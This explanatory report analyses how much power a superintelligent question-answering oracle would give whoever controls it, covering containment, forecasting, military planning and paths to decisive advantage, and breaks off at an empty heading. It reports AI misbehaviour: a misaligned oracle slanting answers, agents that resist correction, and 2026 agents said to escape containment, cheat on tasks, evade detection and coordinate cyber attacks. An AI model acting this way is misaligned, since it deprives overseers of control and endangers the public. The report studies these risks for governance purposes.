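# The power of whoever controls a superintelligent oracle

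## What an oracle is and why its controller matters

In AI research, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. It does not trade shares, send messages or run a laboratory, and people decide what to do with its answers. This report is about superintelligent oracles, which would far outperform the best human experts in practically every field. No such system exists. Researchers took up the idea because it seemed a cautious way to use a superintelligence, since people would stay in control of any action taken. But restricting the machine to answering questions does not limit what the people who hold the only copy can do with those answers.

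### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The usual definition of an oracle goes back to *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines* by the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They described an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" and examined various methods of controlling one. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

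Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with other types of system. A genie receives a high-level command, carries it out and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and acts on its own, possibly for a very long time. Genies and sovereigns are both agents, which here means AIs that themselves act to pursue a goal or follow an order.

Suppose a health ministry wants to end an epidemic. An oracle would give it a vaccine design and a production plan, but the ministry's staff would have to build and run the plant. A genie ordered to produce the vaccine would run the plant itself and then stop. A sovereign with a mandate to protect public health might notice the epidemic before anyone at the ministry did, and would choose how to end it.

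In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace sorted these types by how far the AI acts on a set of preferences and how far humans have a continuing say in what it does. An oracle leaves humans a great deal of say, because nothing happens until somebody acts on its answer.

An oracle can still be powerful because, as Bostrom pointed out, each type of system can stand in for the others. A genie ordered only to answer questions is in practice an oracle. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or write a genie's source code. Even an oracle that answers only yes or no could reveal that code if the user asked whether each binary digit in turn was a zero. At one question per second, extracting a program of a million binary digits would take just under twelve days. A program the size of a trillion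 eight-bit numbers, roughly the scale of a large neural network, would take about 250,000 years. Limiting an oracle's output therefore delays the user, and how long depends on whether the user can find something short that is worth asking for.

Bostrom concluded that the types of superintelligence allow different precautions but ultimately make almost the same things possible. An oracle is the easiest to seal off from the world. Its makers can also run several versions that cannot communicate and release an answer only when all of them give the same one. These precautions sacrifice little capability, because a blueprint that people can inspect and build from achieves almost as much as a machine that builds the thing directly. That is a reason for people worried about the machine itself to favor building an oracle first, but the same capability could also make an oracle very valuable to whoever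 controls it.

### Controllers and operators, misuse and misalignment

The controller is the person or body that makes the final decisions about what the oracle is asked and who sees the answers. An operator is a staff member who runs the system and enters questions under the controller's authority. Bostrom wrote of the power an oracle would give its "operator", but in a large organization the person who enters the questions is rarely the one in charge.

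His account of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, shows how much the number of people working on a project can differ from the number whose wishes count. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The scientists who designed the bomb answered to the US military, which answered to the government, which ultimately answered to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. The chain of control over an oracle might run just as far, or it might stop at a chief executive or a head of state, so an outsider can infer very little from the size of the staff about how many people's wishes count.

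Passwords, vetting and supervision can stop an operator from entering questions without permission, but they cannot stop a controller, who sets the permissions. Bostrom considered an oracle that accepts questions only from a designated authority, but noted that the authority might become corrupt or be blackmailed.

An oracle can cause harm through misalignment or misuse. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned oracle might slant its answers to influence the people who read them. Misuse occurs when people deliberately cause harm with an AI that works as designed. For example, a junta might ask an oracle to identify every officer likely to oppose a coup and receive a correct and complete list.

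Some cases fall outside both definitions. A well-meaning user might ask for a plan, follow it, and get a result that satisfies the wording of the request but defeats its purpose. Bostrom warned that this could happen even when the oracle only reports a solution and humans carry it out. Other cases mix the two. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that misalignment may play a part when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of a system despite its safety training. The developers wanted the system to refuse, but it complied. If the oracle's controller is the malicious party, there may be no such conflict to detect, because the system does what its controller wants.

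### The advantage of being first

In their 2012 article, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom held that the first group with a superintelligent oracle would have immense power and could impose its preferred future on everyone else, and that groups competing to be first would be under pressure to cut corners. They also tentatively suggested voting as a partial remedy. If the winner can dictate terms to the losers, a team that fears coming second has a reason to skip tests that a team without rivals would run. The first oracle put to use could therefore be unsafe, even if oracles are a safer design in principle.

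In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an oracle that works exactly as its makers intended could still serve bad ends. It would be a source of immense power and might give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others combined. He added that this power might be illegitimate and that its holder might not use it for the common good. The oracle could also be extremely dangerous for the person consulting it. For these reasons, he thought it mattered a great deal which questions people ask, in what order, and how they report and distribute the answers, all of which the controller decides.

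Neither text offers measurements, since nobody has built such a machine. The argument depends on how much better the oracle's advice is than the best advice anyone else can get, and on how long that advantage lasts. There is some historical evidence on duration. Bostrom estimated the time between the leader and the nearest follower in six twentieth-century races for strategic technologies, including the fission bomb. The gaps ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to about sixty months for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. Whether a lead of that length would be decisive depends on what the leader can do with it. The historical cases don't settle that, because the leaders in those races did not have superhuman advice on how to use their lead.

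Oracles seem safer than genies, and genies safer than sovereigns, when we consider only the machine and not who controls it. But oracles and genies both give great power to whoever directs them, and that person might be corrupt or unwise. Bostrom argued that a sovereign could in principle serve no particular person or group and could resist attempts to capture it. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer in Grace's reading group, made a similar argument from politics in a comment on *Superintelligence 15*. He argued that aggressive and narcissistic people are common and that institutions normally hold them in check. If one of them controlled an oracle, those checks might fail, which is a reason to want a machine that can refuse a genocidal command.

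To provide that protection, the designers of a sovereign would have to specify its values well enough to leave it in charge, and they could not count on correcting a mistake after switching it on. An oracle would be less demanding to design but would depend more on the institutions around it. Bostrom left the ranking open, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle it without knowing who the controller is.

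### Scientist AI and the return of the oracle

For some years the idea faced an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes. He argued that an oracle cannot exist without goals, because finding a good answer among all possible answers requires deciding what to learn and how to think, and a system needs goals to make those decisions. He suggested that people overlook this because answering a simple question does not feel like wanting anything. If he is right, a superintelligent oracle is a confined agent, and the first worry is whether it can escape.

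The most developed attempt to get round the objection comes from LawZero, a nonprofit. The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

Its programme, Scientist AI, aims at a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) outlined two components: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions, both with an explicit measure of uncertainty. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues formalises the idea. Training starts from a prior P₀, a set of initial probabilities, and a fixed dataset Dₙ of n statements. Asked about a statement y in a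 context x, the Predictor Q should return Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x), where Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). That is, Q should approximate the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after starting from P₀ and taking in all of Dₙ. Two rules are meant to keep goals out. The data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the system learns to explain what people write, including their motives, without imitating it. Training must never reward an answer for what happens after its release, which the paper calls consequence invariance. A predictor of this kind is "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in what its answers bring about.

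The paper presents its proposal as part of the oracle tradition. Earlier work tried to contain a superintelligence that already had preferences, whereas LawZero wants to train the contained system so that preferences are unlikely to form. Whether that answers Yudkowsky depends on a theorem that holds only under stated conditions, and on a data-processing step for which the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm.

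If the method succeeded, the question of who controls the Predictor would become central again, because the safety argument explicitly does not cover people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm. Bengio acknowledged in an interview with *Fortune* that even a safe method could be misused in the wrong hands, and said that the technical work needs strong governance beside it, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). LawZero has accordingly recruited people with experience in human rights and democratic values to guide its decisions. That is a sensible answer for one nonprofit, but it does not bind a company or a state that builds its own version from the published design.

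Bengio and colleagues list three intended uses for an oracle: helping human scientists speed up research, serving as a guardrail that checks the proposed actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build even smarter AI more safely. A controller with exclusive access, meaning that nobody else can consult an equally capable system, would be the only one with this help in research and in building smarter AI.

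### A test case for 2026

The leading commercial systems of 2026 are agents, but consumer products began closer to the oracle. Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as an oracle, and the custom versions that OpenAI linked to outside actions a year later as genies. The labels are loose, since Bostrom had superintelligent systems in mind, but they correctly capture the shift from answering questions to taking actions. According to Infobae, Bengio says most leading laboratories keep betting on autonomous agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. Grace anticipated part of this in 2014. A system that waits for human instructions and consent needs a human on hand, and the delay may put it at too great a disadvantage against systems that proceed without waiting.

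The record of these agents explains why a goal-free alternative attracts interest. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from the preceding months, including agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated to launch cyber attacks. A pure oracle is still a design proposal, and an honest predictor could soon be made part of an agentic system. The 2026 paper notes that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor this way.

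The pure oracle is still a very useful test case. If an oracle is superintelligent, truthful and has no aims of its own, any danger that remains must come from people. We make this generous assumption from here on so that we can study that danger separately. A truthful oracle gives its best estimate, but poor data or a badly posed question can still mislead its controller. The questions are how much power the answers give the controller, against whom the controller can use it (competitors, fellow citizens, foreign states), and what checks, if any, would make the arrangement tolerable to others.

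## How answers become economic, scientific and military power

A controller must take several steps to turn an oracle's answers into money, knowledge or territory, and most of them require people, equipment and time that the oracle does not supply. A controller can therefore gain nothing from a true answer. How much power an oracle gives depends heavily on what its controller already has.

### From a question to a result

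Suppose a carmaker has exclusive access to an oracle and wants a cheaper battery. Someone asks the oracle how to make one, the oracle answers, and someone judges whether to trust the answer. Staff and machines then make the battery, and the carmaker sells cars that use it.

To ask a good question, the engineers need to know what they want. If they ask for the cheapest battery with a given capacity, they may get a correct design for one that wears out in a year or needs a mineral that only a hostile country exports. They can ask the oracle what their first question left out, and a good oracle would help a great deal. But they still have to decide how much battery life to give up for a lower price.

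The quality of an oracle's answers depends on its data. If nobody has measured how a compound behaves in the cold, even a superintelligence may only be able to estimate its behavior or propose an experiment.

The company then has to decide whether to trust the oracle's answer. Engineers can test a battery design by building one, but nobody can run such a test on a forecast of what a rival will do in five years. Even if the oracle is truthful, its controller has to infer this from its record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models software production in which people must review AI-generated work. The usable amount is min(a, φh), where a is the amount the AI produces, h is the human effort spent on review, and φ is the amount that one unit of effort can clear. For example, a team that has 100 hours and can check two designs an hour can use 200 designs, whether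 the oracle produces 300 or three million. A controller who fully trusts the oracle can skip review and avoid this limit, but then loses the chance to notice that the question was wrong.

Carrying out the answer takes factories, money, permits, skilled staff who are willing to do the work, and an organization that acts on what it learns. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) argues that forecasts have limited power when they only appear in a report, and gain power when an organization connects them to alerts, queues and automated responses. The paper is a conceptual essay without measurements, but anyone with an oracle would be tempted to make such connections. If the carmaker lets the answers run its plants directly, it saves time but gives up the human decision that made an oracle seem safe, because the oracle and the machinery together now amount to an agent.

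Finally, the result depends on people outside the company. Customers may dislike the car, or a competitor may cut its prices.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an ordinary adviser is right half the time and each of the other four steps independently succeeds 80% of the time. The chance of overall success is then 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. An adviser who is always right raises it to about 41%, and to do better than that, the company has to improve the other steps. The oracle can help with those too, by suggesting how to word the question or train the workers, but a company with no factory still couldn't make batteries.

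### Predictions and problems

In their 2012 article, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished predictions, which are questions about what would happen if someone did a certain thing, from problems, which are questions about how to achieve a certain goal. The answer to a prediction evaluates an option the user has already thought of. To solve a problem, the oracle must also find the option, and it may find one that no human would have considered.

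Asking an oracle to solve problems generally gives its controller more power than asking it to predict outcomes, because it can take far fewer questions. For example, a plan that involves ten decisions with ten options each has ten billion possible versions. Asking the oracle to predict the outcome of every version, at one question per second, would take about 317 years, while asking it for the best plan takes one question.

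However, a patient user can get much of the same power from predictions. She could ask how likely success is after each possible first step, assuming that she continues sensibly, then choose the best step and repeat. That takes 100 questions instead of ten billion. She could also ask what a first-rate engineering team would write in its final report after ten years of work on the problem. In form this is a prediction, but a full answer would contain the design. This would still be possible with an oracle that only assigns probabilities to statements, like the Predictor that LawZero proposes, but it would be slower because the user would have to supply or build up the statements herself.

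### Trading on forecasts

Predictions are most directly useful in financial markets. A trader who knows something that other traders don't can bet on it within seconds, without building anything or persuading anyone.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast such a trader's money can grow. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before they become public. The wire is noisy, so the message is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. The gambler can bet at even odds, meaning that a winning dollar earns one more dollar. To maximize the long-run growth of his capital, he should stake the fraction 2q − 1 of it on each bet. His capital then grows at the rate

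G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

where G is the average number of doublings per bet. The number of bets he needs for a thousandfold gain is log₂ 1000, which is about 9.97, divided by G. The following figures are illustrations that use this formula.

| Chance that the forecast is right | Share of capital to stake | Growth per bet | Bets for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 2% | 343 |
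| 75% | 50% | 14% | 53 |
| 90% | 80% | 44% | 19 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 |

With one bet per trading day, the trader with 60% forecasts would need about 16 months and the trader with 90% forecasts about four weeks.

Most of the gain from accurate forecasts comes from reinvesting the winnings. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial hosted at Stanford, considers a player who starts with $100 and bets 300 times on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If he bets $1 each time, he can expect to win $60. If he stakes 20% of his capital each time, following Kelly's rule, he would typically end with about $42,000. Staking everything each time would give the highest average outcome, but a single loss would wipe him out. Even with forecasts that were right 90% of the time, he would have only about a 14% chance of surviving 19 such bets.

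The figures in the table are also typical results, not guarantees. After 343 bets with 60% forecasts, roughly one trader in six would have less than 25 times the starting capital through bad luck alone.

These calculations assume that the trader can always find someone to bet against her at the same odds. Kelly pointed out that extra betting on an underpriced outcome lowers the payout, and thought that the same probably happened in stock market speculation. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event occurs sells for 50 cents, but the oracle's controller knows that the true chance is 60%. If her own buying pushes the price to 55 cents, a thousandfold gain takes about 1,360 bets instead of 343. At 60 cents, she has no reason to buy. Fees have a similar effect. If a winning dollar returns $1.60 instead of $2, including the stake, betting on a 60% chance loses money on average, because each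 dollar bet returns 96 cents.

A thin market, one with few buyers and sellers, limits her more simply, by capping the size of her bets. Say she starts with $1 million and nobody will accept more than $1 million on any one bet. With forecasts that are right 60% of the time, she would typically reach $5 million after about 80 bets. After that she cannot raise her stakes, so she gains $200,000 per bet on average and needs almost 5,000 more bets to reach $1 billion. Kelly discussed an extreme case in which a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings, so his capital cannot compound. An oracle's controller could get round part of the limit by trading in many unrelated markets at once, so the largest and most varied markets would matter most to her.

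Success also makes her easier to detect. Under Kelly's rule, each bet multiplies her capital by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability implied by the market's odds. Statisticians use the same ratio to compare two forecasters, so after a thousandfold gain, anyone who can see all her bets has evidence of a thousand to one that her probabilities fit the outcomes better than the market's. Other traders would copy her or refuse to bet against her, and regulators would want to know whether she had inside information. She could hide by spreading her trades across many accounts, but that would take accomplices and time.

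An oracle could still make its controller extremely rich, especially if they start with a large fund and can trade in many markets. But the growth would slow down well before the formula's projections stopped rising.

### Designing technology

When the controller asks the oracle to solve a technological problem, getting from the answer to a result takes many more steps, because a new drug, engine or power plant needs experiments and construction as well as ideas.

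Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose that the oracle's advice makes this part s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

A ten-year project with f = 0.6 has six years of thinking and four years of building and testing. If an oracle's advice makes the thinking ten times faster, the whole project goes about 2.2 times faster. If the advice reduces the thinking time to zero, the project goes 2.5 times faster, because the four years of building and testing remain. Beyond that point, a more intelligent oracle would help only if it also changed the building and testing.

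Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula, which allows for the possibility that a large supply of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If AI multiplies the output of an earlier stage of production by A, the output of the next stage rises by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the later stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0.5, this becomes the simple bottleneck formula, with θ in place of f and A in place of s. Their estimate for software is σ = 0.25, which makes the bottleneck tighter. At that value, with θ = 0.6, even unlimited output at the earlier stage would multiply the later stage's output by only about 1.36. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

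Their estimate comes from data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active users in the same calendar week one year earlier. Among those who had adopted everything up to autonomous coding agents, lines of code rose to about 17 times their previous level. Commits, which are saved bundles of changes, rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in the major app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not increase. The researchers could not tell whether many of the apps were poor or people needed more time to find them.

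The comparison was not a randomized experiment, although a test of the same method on coding tools without AI showed no sign that the two groups had been on different paths beforehand. It also covers ordinary developers using AI whose work still needs a lot of review, whereas a company with an oracle might want one excellent program rather than many mediocre ones. In the model, an improvement close to the final product raises output more than an equal improvement at the beginning, so an oracle could be worth more to that company for help with testing and releasing software than for writing additional code.

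*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized laboratory trial from the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models from three companies, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request.

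Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial did not establish one for the full sequence of tasks.

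In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize an incorrect answer or know what to ask next. Participants also struggled with laboratory technique. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it.

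A truthful oracle would eliminate the wrong answers but not the users' lack of manual skill. Professional biologists with a funded laboratory can carry out a procedure and notice when a suggestion makes no sense. The researchers mention demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained scientists, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for advanced AI. Neither this trial nor the software study measured how much superhuman advice would help experts with plenty of resources, which is the case that matters most for an oracle's controller.

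There is a good argument that such experts would gain much more. The bottleneck formula holds the length of the remaining work fixed, but a superhuman designer could shorten that work too. It might find a drug that needs fewer rounds of testing, or a machine that existing factories can already make. A rich controller could also ask the oracle which twenty experiments to run, then run them all at once. Some delays would remain, such as the wait for a trial that follows patients for five years. The controller's advantage would probably be greatest in fields where a good design is hard to find but quick to build and check.

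### Building better AI

AI research is one of these fields, since much of its execution consists of running programs. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that specialized tools could produce rapid progress in AI without the self-rewriting agent that researchers have often imagined. AI development consists of many separate tasks, such as devising training methods, designing chips and writing tests, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Specialized tools can take over one task after another, and each improvement helps produce better tools for the next round. Drexler described agents as "useful products, not necessary components" of this process.

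He also argued that people can supervise the work without slowing it down much. Basic research needs little intervention because its results do not affect the outside world directly. Human guidance matters more when developers turn the results into applications, but that guidance is part of making something people want.

If he is right, an oracle's controller could obtain better AI without ever giving the oracle control of a computer. Staff could ask for a more efficient training method, run the code it provides, report the results and ask again. This would be slower than Drexler's fully automated version, in which tools pass work to one another without a person copying it across, but it might still be much faster than research without an oracle.

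Drexler expected automation to increase progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound". But developers also need chips and electricity, and a large training run takes time even if everyone already knows how to do it. If thinking and programming made up 95% of a project's duration, instant advice would make the project 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% would take as long as before. A controller with a world-leading oracle and very few chips might do best to sell advice first and buy chips with the proceeds.

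A controller could also use the oracle to improve the oracle itself, and each success would improve the next set of answers. Trading profits and new medicines make a controller richer, but a better oracle could improve every later forecast, design and plan. This route is the most likely to widen an existing lead, although whether the routes together amount to dominance depends on how rivals respond.

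### What no oracle could predict

Some things would remain unpredictable however intelligent the oracle was. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this using chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Simulations give useful forecasts for several days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on historical climate records for the same place.

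Exponential growth explains why more intelligence or better instruments would help so little. If an initial error δ grows as δe^(λt), where λ is its growth rate, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a size Δ, then the forecast lasts for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If the error doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about ten days, and measurements a million times more accurate by about twenty. Heninger and Johnson add that no one can reduce the error to zero, because quantum effects alone leave some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

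Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. An oracle might be unable to predict whether it will rain on a certain day next year but still estimate the number of wet days very well, and an insurer needs only that estimate. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably, and then even this kind of forecast fails. The authors think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behavior unpredictable too, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder and limit an oracle's use for political persuasion.

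A reader who commented on the essay objected that nobody would ask a trustworthy oracle to predict the unpredictable, and that people would instead ask it for plans that do not depend on such predictions. This is a strong objection, and it gives another reason why asking an oracle to solve problems gives more power than asking it for predictions. Chaos limits forecasting much more than it limits what people can achieve with a plan that allows for surprises. For example, a farmer who cannot know next summer's weather can plant several crops and install irrigation.

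Plans of this kind usually need someone to watch what happens and make corrections. Other readers discussed whether a person who understood a chaotic system well enough could steer it with very small pushes. One replied that this works only while the person keeps intervening, and that opponents who observe and react faster can cancel out the pushes. The second point is particularly important in war, where opponents are actively trying to counter each other.

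### Planning a military campaign

A government could ask an oracle how to achieve a political aim by force, or whether to try. The answer might cover which forces to build, how to supply them, and what the enemy would probably do. To advise well, the oracle would need information about the enemy's strength and intentions, because reasoning alone can't reveal the location of every submarine. Wartime codebreaking is the best historical evidence of how much such information helps.

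The government's commanders could check parts of the plan in exercises but could not rehearse the war itself. They might reject the oracle's best ideas if they insisted on understanding every step, but they would find it hard to improvise when something went wrong with a plan they did not understand. The oracle's training also matters. Drexler held that developers can optimize a planning system to give good advice without optimizing it to make people accept that advice.

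Carrying out a military plan takes trained troops, fuel, ammunition and officers who obey. A government that lacks them could ask the oracle how to acquire them, but training a force or building a fleet may take years. So the same advice would be worth more to a large military power than to a small state. A small state might get more use from the oracle by asking it for a cheap defense that would make an invader's losses too high.

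During the fighting, commanders would have to report events to the oracle, wait for an answer and pass on new orders while the enemy was changing the situation. Drexler distinguished tactical from strategic decisions for this reason. In markets and on battlefields, the advantages of fast reactions can push people to hand tactical control to AI systems despite the risks. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and people can evaluate the advice before they act, so there is much less pressure to give up control.

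An oracle would be most useful for strategic decisions. It would be too slow to direct a missile defense second by second, but it could advise a government years in advance on which defense to build. It might also help the government avoid fighting, for example by identifying a demand the other side would accept rather than go to war. The government would need few soldiers to carry out such a plan, as long as the other side believed the threat behind it.

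## Whether advice alone can make one actor dominant

Winning one dispute this way would not make a government dominant. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would have to be able to prevail even if all its rivals joined forces. The claim that an oracle's advice would be enough for this rests on four premises:

1. The advice is far better than any rival can get.
2. The controller can carry it out.
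3. The lead lasts long enough for the results to arrive.
4. Rivals cannot copy the oracle or combine against its controller in time.

Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. A country with vast factories could become dominant with a short lead, while a small company would need a very long one.

Even exclusive access to a superintelligence might not provide good enough advice to make one actor dominant. *Superintelligence 8*, another of Grace's reading group notes, summarizes six abilities that Bostrom thought would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He counted one of these as a "superpower" only if the AI was substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. An oracle might be better at cryptography than any living cryptographer and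 still discover less in a year than all of them working together with their computers.

### Asking the oracle for an agent

The main reason to think advice would suffice is that the restriction on an oracle applies to the machine, not to its controller. Bostrom pointed out that the controller could ask it for the source code of a genie. According to *Superintelligence 15*, he also thought that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI. If so, a controller might already have most of what is needed to build an agent before asking the oracle anything.

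Suppose a company asks its oracle for the code and training method for an agent that will follow the company's orders. Staff train the agent on the company's computers and then run thousands of copies. The copies negotiate with suppliers, write software and direct robots without waiting for an employee to read an answer and pass it on. They also don't resign or talk to journalists. Many of the limits on what an oracle's controller can do come from relying on people to carry out its advice, and the agents would remove those limits. The company would still need chips, electricity, raw materials and time for construction. But on this argument, an oracle is worth at least as much to its controller as the best agent it can help the controller build.

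A controller who moves from an oracle to an agent takes on the misalignment risk that using an oracle avoided. An agent with a badly specified goal acts without waiting for anyone's approval, and it may resist correction.

A truthful oracle could reduce this risk by estimating how likely the agent is to disobey and suggesting a better design. However, it would have to make the estimate before anyone had run the agent in the conditions that matter, and the controller would have to ask about the right dangers. Grace described a similar problem with a genie that previews its plans. The genie must summarize because the future is too large to describe in full, and if it misunderstands what its user values, it cannot reliably choose which details to include. An oracle predicting an agent's behavior would face the same difficulty if its controller had not managed to explain what would count as a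 disaster.

Suppose the oracle gives each new generation of agents a 95% chance of staying under control. If the generations are independent, the chance that the first five all stay under control is about 77%. A cautious controller might stop after one generation or build none, but one who feared losing the lead might continue, and everyone else would share the risk without a say in the decision.

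A controller who refuses to take this risk must rely on human staff and existing machines, which makes it much less certain that the advice would be enough for dominance.

### Davis's objection

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) questioned the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans an enormous gain in power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had produced no such gain. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to compare to humans as humans compare to mice. Davis asked what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant's far bigger brain does not let it rule over mice.

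Davis also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and he accused Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom had claimed neither that intelligence could be infinite nor that it could produce omnipotence. That correction is fair, but it does not answer Davis's elephant comparison, which requires only that large gains in intelligence sometimes bring small gains in power.

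Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed where human power comes from. One suggested that it comes more from our ability to store and pass on knowledge than from general intelligence. Another pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had little of the power people have today, and attributed the difference to accumulated culture. A third objected that those early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

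If accumulated knowledge is the main source of power, an oracle would start with a great advantage, because it could learn from nearly everything people have written. But much of what a civilization has accumulated is ports, machine tools, trained workers and habits of cooperation. An oracle can describe these things, but its controller would still have to build them or take them from somebody.

Speed could decide a conflict, since a side that needs ten months to find a countermeasure may lose to one that needs a month to find the next attack. Davis wrote that running a machine faster only saves time, because a machine that is ten times slower can do the same work if its owner waits ten times as long. That is true of a scientist working alone, but it is less reassuring than he intended when an opponent can act during the wait. His objection gives good grounds for doubting that power grows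 in proportion to intelligence, but a limited advantage could still be large enough to win.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An oracle's controller might try to become dominant simply by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose an actor produces a share a of world output and grows at a continuous rate g, while the rest of the world grows at rate h. The ratio of the actor's output to everyone else's starts at a/(1 − a) and is multiplied by e^((g − h)t) after t years. The actor passes half of the total when this ratio reaches 1, which happens after

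t = ln((1 − a)/a) / (g − h) years.

The table gives illustrative results for g = 0.30, which means growth of about 35% a year. No large economy has sustained growth close to that rate. In the middle column, the rest of the world grows at h = 0.03. In the last column, it learns enough from the leader to grow at h = 0.15.

| Starting share of world output | Years to pass half if the rest grow at 0.03 | Years to pass half if the rest grow at 0.15 |
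|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26 | 46 |
| 5% | 11 | 20 |
| 25% | 4 | 7 |

A superpower that starts with a quarter of the world economy could pass half in about four years, while a very large company that starts with a thousandth would need about 26. The second assumption about the rest of the world is probably more realistic, because it is hard to grow that fast without trading. The leader would have to sell its better medicines and machines, and the buyers would become more productive too.

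Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) and the discussion below it considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented that even this increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another reader thought the requirement was too strong, because a project could gain a decisive advantage by overpowering a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, without producing half of the world's output.

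### Why a military breakthrough would need less

Armed forces use only a small part of the world's output, so an actor could overpower them without producing half of the world's output itself. Suppose every country spends 3% of its output on defense. An actor with 5% of world output would have to spend 57% of its output on its military to match everyone else combined. If an oracle showed it how to make each dollar of military spending ten times as effective, 5.7% would be enough. Some breakthroughs might require even less spending. A reliable way to find and disable an opponent's nuclear weapons would remove that opponent's main means of resistance, however large its economy was.

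The closest historical case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945, and Grace's readers disagreed about what it showed. Joshua Fox argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, had good air defenses, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace found Fox's scenario plausible, but noted that the United States already made up a large fraction of the world and that a small group would have struggled to do the same.

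Nobody can test what would have happened, but the disagreement is mostly about how many bombs the United States had and whether its aircraft could deliver them. A better bomb design would not have settled either question. An actor with a new weapon would have to produce enough of it before rivals noticed the factories and tests. Otherwise, those rivals could prepare a defense or attack first.

### Copying and coalitions

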